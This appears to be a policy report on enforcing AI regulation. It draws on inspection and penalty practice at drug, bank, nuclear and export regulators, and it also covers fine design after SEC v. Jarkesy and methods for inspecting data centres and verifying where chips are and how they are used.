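The rule covers only securities law, so an AI engineer who wanted to report a dangerous training run could rely on it only if the danger also meant that the company had misled investors. An AI law would need its own version, covering contractors and former staff as well as employees, because people other than current employees may do much of the testing and data work at an AI company.

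Inspectors also need to talk to people without a manager or company lawyer in the room. NRC rules let inspectors consult workers privately and let workers approach inspectors themselves. The FDA treats blocking access to staff as limiting an inspection. According to a PCAOB fact sheet, Chinese authorities facilitated every interview the board requested during its 2022 inspections. The IAEA has no comparable power. In 2025 Iran used its right to reject individual inspectors to bar two experienced ones who had mistakenly taken some pages about the Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The IAEA returned the pages and called Iran's decision unjustified because the mistake had not breached confidentiality.

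A right to private interviews may not be enough where people fear their government. In November 2002 the Security Council gave UN inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private. On 7 March 2003 Blix told the council that the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Others wanted an official present or a tape recorder running. Some may have had nothing to hide and wanted proof for Iraq's security services that they had said nothing disloyal.

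Inspectors can make it safer for staff to speak by interviewing everyone in a group. If they ask to see only the two engineers named in an anonymous tip, managers will know whom to suspect. Half-hour interviews with all 40 people on a team would let anyone with something to report speak to an inspector without standing out. These would take 20 hours of an inspector's time, which a regulator with a few large AI developers to watch could spare.

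## Choosing penalties after a violation is found

Once inspectors have found a violation, the regulator needs a penalty that will change what the company does. American drug, bank and nuclear regulators can respond with anything from a written warning to closure or something close to it, but they seldom use the harsher penalties.

### Drug makers

The FDA's first enforcement step is Form 483, which lists the problems investigators found and carries no penalty. Companies usually reply within 15 business days, and many cases end at this step because the FDA accepts the company's promise to fix the problems.

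If the reply doesn't satisfy the FDA, the agency may send a public warning letter. The letter imposes no fine either, but until the company fixes the faults, the FDA may refuse to approve new drugs that the plant would make. For a company with a valuable product awaiting approval, the delay can cost more than a fine.

The FDA has to go to court to take stronger action against an American plant. The Justice Department can ask a judge to stop production until the company has repaired its plant. Most companies then negotiate a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The decree usually requires outside experts to check the plant, and it may include a large payment, such as the $500 million Schering-Plough agreed to pay in 2002. The government can also ask a court to have federal marshals seize the drugs.

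Prosecution is the most severe response. A first offence with no intent to deceive can bring a year in prison. The drug act sets the fine for it at $1,000, but a general sentencing law raises that to as much as $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for a company, or $250,000 and $500,000 if someone died. A court can instead set the fine at twice what the offender gained. Fraud carries up to three years in prison. Anyone who knowingly adulterates a drug in a way likely to kill or seriously harm people faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

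Executives can be guilty of the lesser offence without having known about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left the cleaning to subordinates, but the Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. Park was fined $250. In 2015 a judge used the same rule, now called the Park doctrine, to sentence two egg company executives to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors rarely rely on the doctrine, and jailing people for something they did not know about is hard to defend, but it gives executives a good reason to read warning letters.

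### Banks

Bank examiners normally start with a "matter requiring attention", a private warning that the bank's board must answer by a deadline. If the bank does too little, its regulator may negotiate a private agreement. The regulator may then issue a public order to stop a practice or raise more capital, and breaking that order is a violation.

Daily fines come in three tiers. The current maximum amounts appear in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Notification of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025):

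- $12,567 a day for breaking a law, rule or order.
- $62,829 a day for more serious cases, such as a pattern of misconduct or a violation that causes more than a minimal loss.
- $2,513,215 a day for a knowing violation that knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss or gain.

A footnote to an earlier Federal Register notice caps the top tier for a national bank at 1 per cent of its assets if that is less than the fixed maximum, which matters only to banks with less than about $250 million in assets. A government shutdown stopped statisticians from producing the October 2025 inflation figure, so the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The 2025 amounts therefore still apply. At the top rate, a violation that lasted a year could cost $917 million.

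Regulators can also remove a bank's officers and ban them from the industry. In 2024 the FDIC banned Frank William Bonan II, former chairman of a small Illinois bank, and fined him $105,000, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. He had steered a $1.25 million loan to a new company whose backers were his own employees and had little money, and the bank wrote off about $500,000.

The last step is to end a bank's deposit insurance, after a hearing. Few depositors would stay, so this amounts to closure. Ending the insurance is rarely necessary, because the authority that chartered a failing bank usually closes it first.

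### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades violations from severity level IV, the least serious, to level I. It rates reactor inspection findings by colour instead, from green through white and yellow to red. The agency publishes examples of violations at each severity level, which limits how much the result depends on the individual inspector. It updated several of these examples in *Revision of the NRC Enforcement Policy* (2026).

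The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can impose fines of up to $372,240 per violation per day, according to its *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It can also order a company to change how it operates, suspend or revoke its licence, and ban individuals from nuclear work. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed closed for about two years.

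A shutdown costs a reactor's owner far more than a fine. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, more than twice the maximum daily fine for one violation. After workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the NRC fined the owner $5.45 million, a record. Two years of repairs and replacement electricity cost the company about $600 million.

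### Why most cases end near the bottom

In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated actions, its term for enforcement actions over more serious violations. In 56 of them it issued a notice with no fine, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Twelve came with fines, none of them against a reactor owner. The fines totaled $203,400, less than the maximum for a single violation on a single day. The NRC regards the large share of notices without fines as a good sign, which it takes to mean that most licensees find and correct their own violations. But a lenient agency would produce the same figures, so we can't tell from them whether licensees are correcting their own violations or the NRC is being lenient.

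Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the standard defence of escalating penalties in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings, fines and prosecution, and loss of the licence at the tip. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Persuasion works because firms know the regulator can move up to harsher penalties. Most firms will fix a fault when an official points it out, and firms that expect punishment for every fault have a reason to hide problems.

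Suppose a regulator finds 200 firms in violation each year, sends each a warning letter, and has enough lawyers for ten court cases. If 190 firms obey, the regulator can take the other ten to court, so ignoring a letter is foolish. If 100 firms ignore their letters, each has only a one in ten chance of being taken to court, and ignoring the letter may make sense. With the same budget, the regulator can therefore end up with firms that mostly obey or firms that mostly don't, depending on what they expect other firms to do.

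The enforcement pyramid also needs penalties between warning letters and closure. A regulator that has only those two options will not close a firm over a moderate fault, and the firm knows this. Banks face a wider range of penalties and seldom contest them. In 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency began 36 formal enforcement actions, and only seven went to a contested hearing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Fifth Circuit Rejection of Challenge to OCC Enforcement*.

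The regulation scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in 2008 that escalating penalties step by step may be wrong where the risk is catastrophic, and that the regulator may need to start with penalties near the most severe. This is a strong objection for AI. If an inspector finds that a company is about to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the regulator can't send a letter and wait 15 days for a reply.

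### Thirty-one warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Other critics say that firms learn to live with private warnings. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology start-ups, put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. When it closed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

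Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, published a review that April. Examiners had found weaknesses in late 2021 in how the bank planned for sudden withdrawals, yet they still rated the bank satisfactory in that area. In summer 2022 they began drafting a private agreement that would have required fixes, but they had not finished it when the bank failed more than six months later. Barr concluded that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act, and he partly blamed pressure to reduce the burden on banks.

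Silicon Valley Bank's failure is good evidence that warnings do little when nobody follows them up. It is weaker evidence against private warnings in general, because the public never hears about the banks that obeyed. The current leaders of the bank agencies are more worried that examiners issue too many findings about paperwork and miss the dangers. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit these warnings mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. That might have made the warnings at Silicon Valley Bank fewer and clearer, but the examiners had already identified the danger from sudden withdrawals, and a shorter list would not have made them act on it.

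An AI regulator could automatically replace a private warning with a public order if a developer missed the deadline for fixing a serious fault. A senior official could delay the order only by giving written reasons.

### How large a fine has to be

The reasoning that sets the penalty for shredding records applies to any violation. A fine deters a company driven by money only if

pF > G

where p is the chance that the company ends up paying, F is the fine and G is the gain from the violation. Suppose an AI developer would gain $500 million by skipping required safety tests and releasing a model early, and the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. Then p must exceed 500 ÷ 1,200, or about 42 per cent.

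That probability is harder to reach than it may seem, because inspectors have to find the violation and the agency then has to prove it and choose to impose a fine. If inspectors find 80 per cent of such violations and the agency fines three-quarters of the companies it catches, p is 60 per cent, which is enough if the fine is the maximum. But agencies seldom impose the maximum. If the average fine is half the maximum, or $600 million, the company expects to pay 60 per cent of that, or $360 million, and skipping the tests is profitable again.

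If the regulator took back the gain as well as imposing a fine, the company would lose $1.7 billion if caught, and p would need to exceed only 29 per cent. Setting the maximum fine as a share of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does, also keeps fines from becoming too small to matter as a company grows.

The formula leaves out several factors. A violation can cost a company customers, though this is a weak threat when they have no alternative supplier. Shareholders pay the fine, while the manager who skipped the tests may already have collected a bonus. Personal liability of the kind Park faced puts the manager at risk too. Losing a licence can outweigh everything else. If the right to train large models is worth $10 billion to a company, a 5 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $500 million, as much as the company would gain by cheating.

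The formula also assumes that the company weighs the violation against the fine. The owner of the Davis-Besse reactor did not, because it did not know the reactor had a hole in it. Larger fines might have made the owner look harder, but better inspections would have helped more directly. Fines also cannot cover a harm much larger than the company's value, since a bankrupt company cannot pay.

### Firms too important to close

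The threat of closure is weaker when the public needs what the firm makes. The Intas plant in India where staff tore up records supplied about half of the cisplatin used in the United States. Cisplatin is a cheap drug used against many cancers, including testicular, ovarian and lung cancer. Intas stopped production after the FDA's inspection in late 2022, and by February 2023 the United States had a shortage. In a survey that May, 70 per cent of large cancer centres reported a shortage of cisplatin and 93 per cent a shortage of carboplatin, the usual substitute.

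To ease the shortage, the FDA let a Chinese manufacturer, Qilu, ship cisplatin that the agency had never approved for American sale. When it put the Intas plant on an import alert, it also let the company keep sending some drugs in short supply, with extra checks. The cisplatin shortage ended in June 2024.

The choice was defensible, since a patient who misses chemotherapy faces a more certain danger than one who receives a drug with doubtful paperwork. But it shows other manufacturers that a company with a large enough share of the market will not lose all of its American sales. ProPublica reported in 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on more than 20 foreign factories. It also reported that the agency did not routinely test the exempted products and that doctors and patients mostly did not know about the exemptions.

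One way to punish a firm whose closure would do too much harm is to restrict only part of its business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, which had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets. Customers kept their accounts, and the cap stayed in place until June 2025. An AI regulator could similarly forbid a developer to start large new training runs while hospitals and businesses went on using its existing models. The developer would fall further behind its rivals each month, a severe penalty in that industry.

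A partial restriction can also come with a monitor. In 2009 a virus contaminated a Genzyme plant in Massachusetts that made drugs for rare inherited diseases, and patients had to ration them. A consent decree the next year let the plant keep running, but Genzyme had to pay $175 million, move part of its production elsewhere and accept years of checks by an outside expert. If it missed its deadlines, it would owe a further $15,000 a day for each affected drug. A weakness of monitors is that the company usually pays them and, as with HSBC, the public may never see their reports.

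Stockpiles let a regulator close a plant that the country depends on. If a plant makes half of a country's supply and would need a year to recover, six months of national demand in storage would cover the gap, even if no other manufacturer increased its output. Makers of a cheap drug have little reason to store that much, so governments have to require it or pay for it. The equivalent for AI would be an older model kept available for customers to switch to if the regulator withdrew the newest one.

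Nuclear regulators have a milder version of the same problem, since shutting down a reactor during a heatwave or a storm can leave people without power. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC can issue notices of enforcement discretion, which let a reactor keep running for a short time without meeting a licence condition.

### Fines that need a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that English and early American common-law courts heard. Agencies have long imposed fines without juries, using their own administrative judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not do this in securities fraud cases. The Court reasoned that a fine meant to punish is a common-law remedy and that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud.

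Under an exception for "public rights", Congress may leave matters such as tax, immigration and patents to agencies. The Court has never fully defined this exception. *Jarkesy* did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed agency fines for breaches of workplace safety rules, because those rules resembled a detailed building code and did not come from the common law. Appeals courts have since had to decide whether each agency's fines are more like those in *Jarkesy* or those in *Atlas Roofing*. Most of the rulings below come from a survey in the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026).

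| Violation and agency | Court and case | May the agency fine without a jury? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud (SEC) | Supreme Court, *Jarkesy*, 2024 | No |
| Carriers' misuse of customers' location data (Federal Communications Commission) | Supreme Court, *FCC v. AT&T*, June 2026 | Yes, because the order does not bind the company |
| Unsafe air shipment of hazardous goods (Federal Aviation Administration) | Third Circuit, *Axalta* | Yes |
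| Poor care in nursing homes (Department of Health and Human Services) | Fourth Circuit, *Sligo Creek* | Yes |
| Unsafe banking (OCC) | Fifth Circuit, *Ortega*, 2025 | Yes |
| Unsafe banking (FDIC) | Seventh Circuit, *Bonan*, August 2026 | Yes |
| Broken promises to foreign farm workers (Labor Department) | Third Circuit, *Sun Valley* | No, but the Supreme Court is reviewing the case |
| Sale of unauthorised vapes (FDA) | Fifth Circuit, *Texas Tobacco Barn*, June 2026 | No |

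The farm lost its housing and kitchen case at the Labor Department but won on appeal because the job offer worked like a contract, and ordinary courts have always heard contract disputes. The nursing home rules, by contrast, were new duties created by Congress, and the agency could impose a fine even if no resident was harmed. In the vape case, *Texas Tobacco Barn v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the Fifth Circuit threw out a $19,192 fine. The judges compared the sale of "adulterated" vapes to old lawsuits over bad food and wine, and found no history of leaving such cases to officials alone.

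*Barn-Burned* (Dickos, 2026) calls the vape ruling, decided 2–1, the most severe blow yet to the FDA's power to fine. In September the government dropped its appeal in a similar case, according to *FDA, Vape Company Agree To Dismiss 5th Circuit Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling barely affects the FDA's escalating enforcement steps for badly made drugs, because the more severe steps already go through a court.

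Bank fines have survived so far, though the Seventh Circuit called Bonan's case a "close and challenging call". In March 2026 the full Fifth Circuit left in place a ruling that trial courts may not stop FDIC proceedings midway, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The NRC's fines are probably safe because its technical rules look much like the ones in *Atlas Roofing*, though none of the rulings in the Congressional Research Service's survey concerns the NRC.

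Orders that carry no fine may also be open to challenge. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit applied *Jarkesy*'s reasoning to a Federal Trade Commission order that the software company Intuit stop advertising its tax products as free. If other courts agree, an AI regulator might have to go to court before it could order a developer to withdraw misleading safety claims.

### Writing a fine that survives

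Congress can copy the penalty process that the Supreme Court upheld, eight to one, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T $57 million and other carriers different amounts. The Court upheld the process because nobody has to pay until the Justice Department sues and wins a new jury trial, in which the agency's findings carry no weight. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) adds that an unpaid order accrues no interest and that the agency may not use it against the company in other proceedings. The vape law failed because a seller who refused to pay could not contest the agency's decision at trial.

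In *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, on Notice & Comment, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting the Federal Communications Commission sees the decision as a sign that the Court wants to contain *Jarkesy*. The Court did correct a lower court that had gone too far, but it did so because the order was not binding, and it did not address which fines fall under public rights.

The model's main drawback is delay. The Justice Department has up to five years to sue, and it may decline. Suppose an AI developer gains its $500 million now and pays the $1.2 billion fine in five years. If the company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, the fine is worth about $745 million today, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed 67 per cent, instead of 42, to make the violation unprofitable. Congress could shorten the delay by letting the AI regulator bring its own lawsuits and letting companies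 give up a jury trial for a quicker hearing before the agency.

It could also write duties that resemble a building code, such as requiring developers to log every training run above a stated size. That rule has no common-law equivalent, unlike a rule against misleading the public about a model's safety, which closely resembles the law of fraud. The choice of appeals court also matters. Vape sellers may appeal wherever they do business, and a large AI company does business everywhere, so it would probably choose the Fifth Circuit unless the law sent every appeal to one court.

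The Supreme Court may soon redraw these lines. On 10 November 2026 it heard the case of Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that would owe more than $212,000 in fines and nearly $370,000 in back pay if the Labor Department wins (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*). The justices seemed divided (KJZZ, 2026, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine*). Justice Kagan asked the government's lawyer why agencies should not always go to court, and he or she replied that this would be "catastrophic" because agencies could bring far fewer cases. Fritze expects a decision in mid-2027. An AI law passed before then would be safest if it made a jury trial available for every fine.

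## Inspecting a data centre

An inspector who walks through a data centre can count the chips, read their type from the labels, and check whether the seals on racks and network cables are intact. The inspector can also compare the rooms, electricity supply and cooling plant with what the operator declared. None of this shows what the chips are computing, because a rack training a model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

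Electricity and cooling are worth checking because they are hard to fake. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 racks, each holding 72 chips and drawing about 120 kilowatts. With a fifth more for cooling and other losses, the site should need about 144 megawatts. If the meter shows 200 megawatts, the operator has to explain the other 56, which could power and cool nearly 400 more racks. Inefficient cooling in an old building might account for most of the difference, so the inspector would look at the cooling plant before accusing the operator.

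### Cloud companies under financial law

Financial regulators can already enter some of the buildings an AI inspectorate would want to see, because banks run much of their business on rented computers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, lets the EU's three financial authorities designate technology companies as critical to finance. One of the three becomes the company's "Lead Overseer", and its staff may enter any of the company's business premises, seal rooms and records during an inspection, copy files, and question the company's representatives. They must give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or where notice would make the inspection pointless.

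A company that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion:

€40 billion ÷ 365 × 1% ≈ €1.1 million a day, or about €200 million over six months

The penalty comes to half of 1 per cent of a year's turnover, so a company hiding something worth more than €200 million would do better to refuse. The penalty also cannot start until at least 30 days after the company learns what it has to do, which is plenty of time to rewire a data hall.

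The Act's stronger threat works through the company's customers. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their contracts with a provider that has not dealt with the risks the overseer identified. But a large bank may need years to move its systems elsewhere, and the Act requires regulators to give it time. An order would therefore take effect slowly, and regulators would hesitate to issue one for the same reason the FDA hesitated over Intas.

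Outside the EU, the overseer may inspect only if the company consents and the foreign government does not object. Even then, its staff may not seal anything or summon the company's representatives. If they cannot get in, the overseer works from the facts it has and takes the missing information into account in its recommendations. Under an agreement that EU and British regulators signed in January 2026, the EU side will typically notify the British three to six weeks before a visit, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. That much notice is harmless when inspecting a cloud company's backup arrangements, but it would make an inspection useless for finding chips that someone wanted to move.

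The authorities published their first list of critical companies on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 companies include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, according to Pinsent Masons, and Equinix and InterXion, according to PwC Legal. Equinix and InterXion mainly provide buildings, power and connections for other companies' machines, so an AI law that put duties on the owner of the building, as well as on the company using the chips, would have a precedent.

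The authorities planned 2026 as their first full year of oversight, including initial examinations. PwC Legal reports that by July they had taken no enforcement action against any of the 19 providers. The EBA's *DORA oversight* explains how examinations fit into the process but does not name one that has taken place. As far as the public record shows, no European official has yet used the power to seal a cloud company's server room.

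Under a narrower British scheme, financial regulators have overseen Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 13 July 2026, but they will spend the first year mapping risks rather than enforcing, according to IBTimes UK's *Banking Outages Put Big Tech in the Spotlight* (2026). The scheme covers only the important services these companies sell to the financial sector. DORA inspections are similarly limited to systems that serve financial firms or contribute to that service. A hall of chips rented by an AI developer would usually fall outside both schemes.

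### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

In April 2019, officials from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon site in Virginia to examine its backup systems and its ability to keep running through a failure. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, an article on Risk.net, calls this the first formal examination of a cloud provider. The Wall Street Journal broke the story that August. According to Singh's (2019) summary, the examiners could read some documents on Amazon's laptops but could take nothing away. An Amazon employee chaperoned them, according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*.

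When the examiners later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how the Federal Reserve would store and use them, who would see them and for how long, Banking Dive reports. Regulators may have found this obstructive, but the later theft of the OCC's emails showed that the questions were good ones. Even so, Amazon was setting the terms of its own examination. DORA settles this in advance by giving officials the right to take certified copies.

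While the examiners were in Virginia, a former Amazon employee was taking data on 106 million people from a database that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's machines. The examiners did not know and could hardly have found out, because they were studying how Amazon's systems would survive a breakdown, and the thief had got in through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. An inspector can therefore find no fault with a data centre and still miss alarming activity on a tenant's machines.

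### Checking chips after export

The United States also inspects some goods after export. In an end-use check, an American official visits the foreign buyer to find out whether the company is real, the goods are there, and staff are using them as agreed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these checks, and advanced AI chips are among the goods whose export it controls. American officials have no right to enter a company abroad, so each check depends on the host government's cooperation.

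Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US Commerce official, said China's commerce ministry routinely constrained the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

In October 2022 the agency put 31 Chinese companies on its Unverified List because it had been unable to complete checks on them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Exporters may still sell to a company on this list, but with more paperwork and fewer exemptions. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the timetable in the accompanying memo. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of the request, the company goes on the Unverified List. If its government keeps blocking the check for another 60 days, officials begin the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A company on that list needs a licence to receive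 American goods, and the US government usually refuses one.

Like the American law on Chinese audits, this punishes a company for what its government does, in the hope that the company will complain to its government. It seems to have worked quickly with China. By mid-December 2022 American officials had finished checks on about 25 Chinese companies and taken them off the Unverified List. Russia still refused to cooperate, and the United States moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. These outcomes fit the refusal rule, since Chinese companies wanted American technology and most Russian ones had already lost access to it because of the war in Ukraine.

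### Megaspeed

Under the 60-day timetable, a company faces listing only if a requested check does not take place, so the timetable has no effect when American officials merely suspect a company in a cooperative country.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it was diverting them to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Commerce agents pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that it then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper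 procedure.

The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export law. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that, just before the listing, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China, and then returned. China calls the accusation groundless. The listing therefore reflects political pressure more than anything inspectors found, and it came at least 22 months after the inquiry opened.

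The listing's effect is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks it does almost nothing, because it omits a footnote that extends such bans to chips made abroad, and Nvidia's are mostly made in Taiwan. BIS rejects this. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, in Tom's Hardware, mostly supports the agency's view, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they come from.

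Counting chips could not have settled the matter, because a company in China could have rented the chips over the internet even if every one had stayed in its declared rack in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule meant to close this loophole. Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although American companies can still supply their own data centres there.

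The United States could grant a licence on the condition that the buyer admits inspectors and keeps records of who rents the chips. It could do the same for sales to China, which the administration began to allow for one type of Nvidia chip in December 2025. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Once such chips arrive, American officials can see them only if the Chinese government agrees, so the United States should settle the terms of inspection before shipment.

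### How many racks to open

A large data centre has too many racks for a small team to examine each one, so inspectors have to sample. Call a rack "altered" if someone has removed chips, swapped them for another type or connected them to an undeclared network. If a site has N racks, of which d are altered, and inspectors choose n at random, any one altered rack escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting that equal to 1 − P, where P is the chance of finding at least one, gives the number of racks to open:

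n ≈ N(1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

For a site with 1,000 racks and a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one:

| Altered racks | Chips in them, at 72 a rack | Racks to open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 950 |
| 10 | 720 | 259 |
| 100 | 7,200 | 30 |

A bigger site is not proportionally easier to inspect. If ten of 10,000 racks had been altered, inspectors would have to open about 2,590, still a quarter of the total. They can open fewer if a violation needs many racks. Rule-makers should therefore decide how many chips a violation must involve to matter, and set the sample size from that number. If they are concerned only with runs on thousands of chips, a short visit can be enough.

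At ten minutes a rack, one team would need about 43 hours to open 259 racks, and four teams would need about 11. In the half-day that China sometimes allowed, one team could open about 24 racks, which would give it only a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise an altered rack when they open it. If they miss half of them, they have to open 518 racks instead of 259. If only one rack is altered, inspectors who opened every rack would still have only a 50% chance of noticing it. Better instruments, such as a reader that checks each chip's serial number electronically, may then help more than extra inspectors.

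Sampling racks has the same weakness as choosing rooms at random on a chemical site, because staff can move things before inspectors reach them. But racks are harder to move than flasks. A modern liquid-cooled rack weighs more than a tonne, and staff would have trouble moving several within the two hours' notice that centrifuge plants get. They could still hide what the racks were running, since an engineer can stop a job in seconds.

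### Watching between visits

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing security cameras if they had access. The cameras would mainly be there to check that no declared chip left the building. They could point at doors and loading bays without recording what is on any screen.

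Seals are harder to use in data centres than in nuclear plants, where a cask of used fuel can stay shut for years. Data centre technicians replace failed parts all the time. If 5 per cent of the chips on a site with 72,000 failed each year, staff would remove about ten a day, and a seal that they break every day proves little. The operator could instead record each replacement on camera and keep the broken chips for inspectors to examine. Seals would suit parts that rarely change, such as network switches.

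Limiting network speed would restrict what the chips could do without revealing what they were doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything outside. If each chip produces 1,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, the group needs about 4 megabits a second to send its answers. At that speed, a terabyte of training data or model weights would take 23 days to leave the group.

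Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. The margin may shrink, however, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. A hundredfold saving would cut 23 days to less than six hours. Owners of models that produce images or video would also have a fair reason to ask for a faster link, since those models need one.

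Inspectors could also check a chip's location without visiting. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner reveals only the chip's rough location.

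The location test finds only the key stored in a chip, so someone who extracted the key could leave it on a cheap device in Singapore and take the chip anywhere. A switched-off chip does not reply, so the rules must set how long a chip can go without replying before someone looks for it. A chip's location also does not show who is renting it. Still, location checks are the proposal closest to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act, which would require them on exported chips, is one of several bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

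Other devices would be designed to show what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. The taps could be fitted to existing machines, but they would handle the secrets the owner wants to protect, and much of the technology does not exist yet. Counters built into the chips could measure the computation directly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that one widely used Nvidia chip already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

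Ansari also reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it. But if 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, software that was right 95 per cent of the time on each kind of job would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Nobody has properly tested how accurate the software is when an operator disguises the training.

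| Method | Access needed | Secrets exposed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, seals | Entry to the site | Layout and number of chips | Possible now |
| Operator's billing records | The operator's files | Customers' names and how much they use | Possible now |
| Limits on the network | Entry and control of the cabling | Network layout | Probably minor engineering |
| Location reports from chips | None, once the chips have the feature | Rough location | Needs chips that protect their keys |
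| Taps between chips | Devices on internal links | Models, data and code, if the device leaks | Needs research |
| Counters on chips | New or modified chips | Amount of computation | Several years away |
| Searches for undeclared sites | None | Little about the company | Rough methods exist now |

Inspection methods that could be used now mostly show what hardware a data centre has and who pays for it. Methods that would show what the hardware is used for are still in development. Until they are ready, inspectors who need to know will have to rely on the developer's staff and records.

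### Clusters that nobody declared

All of these checks except the last start from a list of known sites. Anyone planning a forbidden training run would keep the building off the list, as Iraq did with its enrichment work.

Very large sites are hard to hide. At the power use assumed above, 100,000 chips need about 200 megawatts, and satellites can detect the construction and waste heat. But 5,000 chips need only about 10 megawatts, and their heat could be mistaken for a factory's. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a modest site that could join others in one large training run, because developers are getting better at spreading training across distant buildings. They conclude that governments should track chips and not rely on finding secret buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so counting has to start in only a few places.

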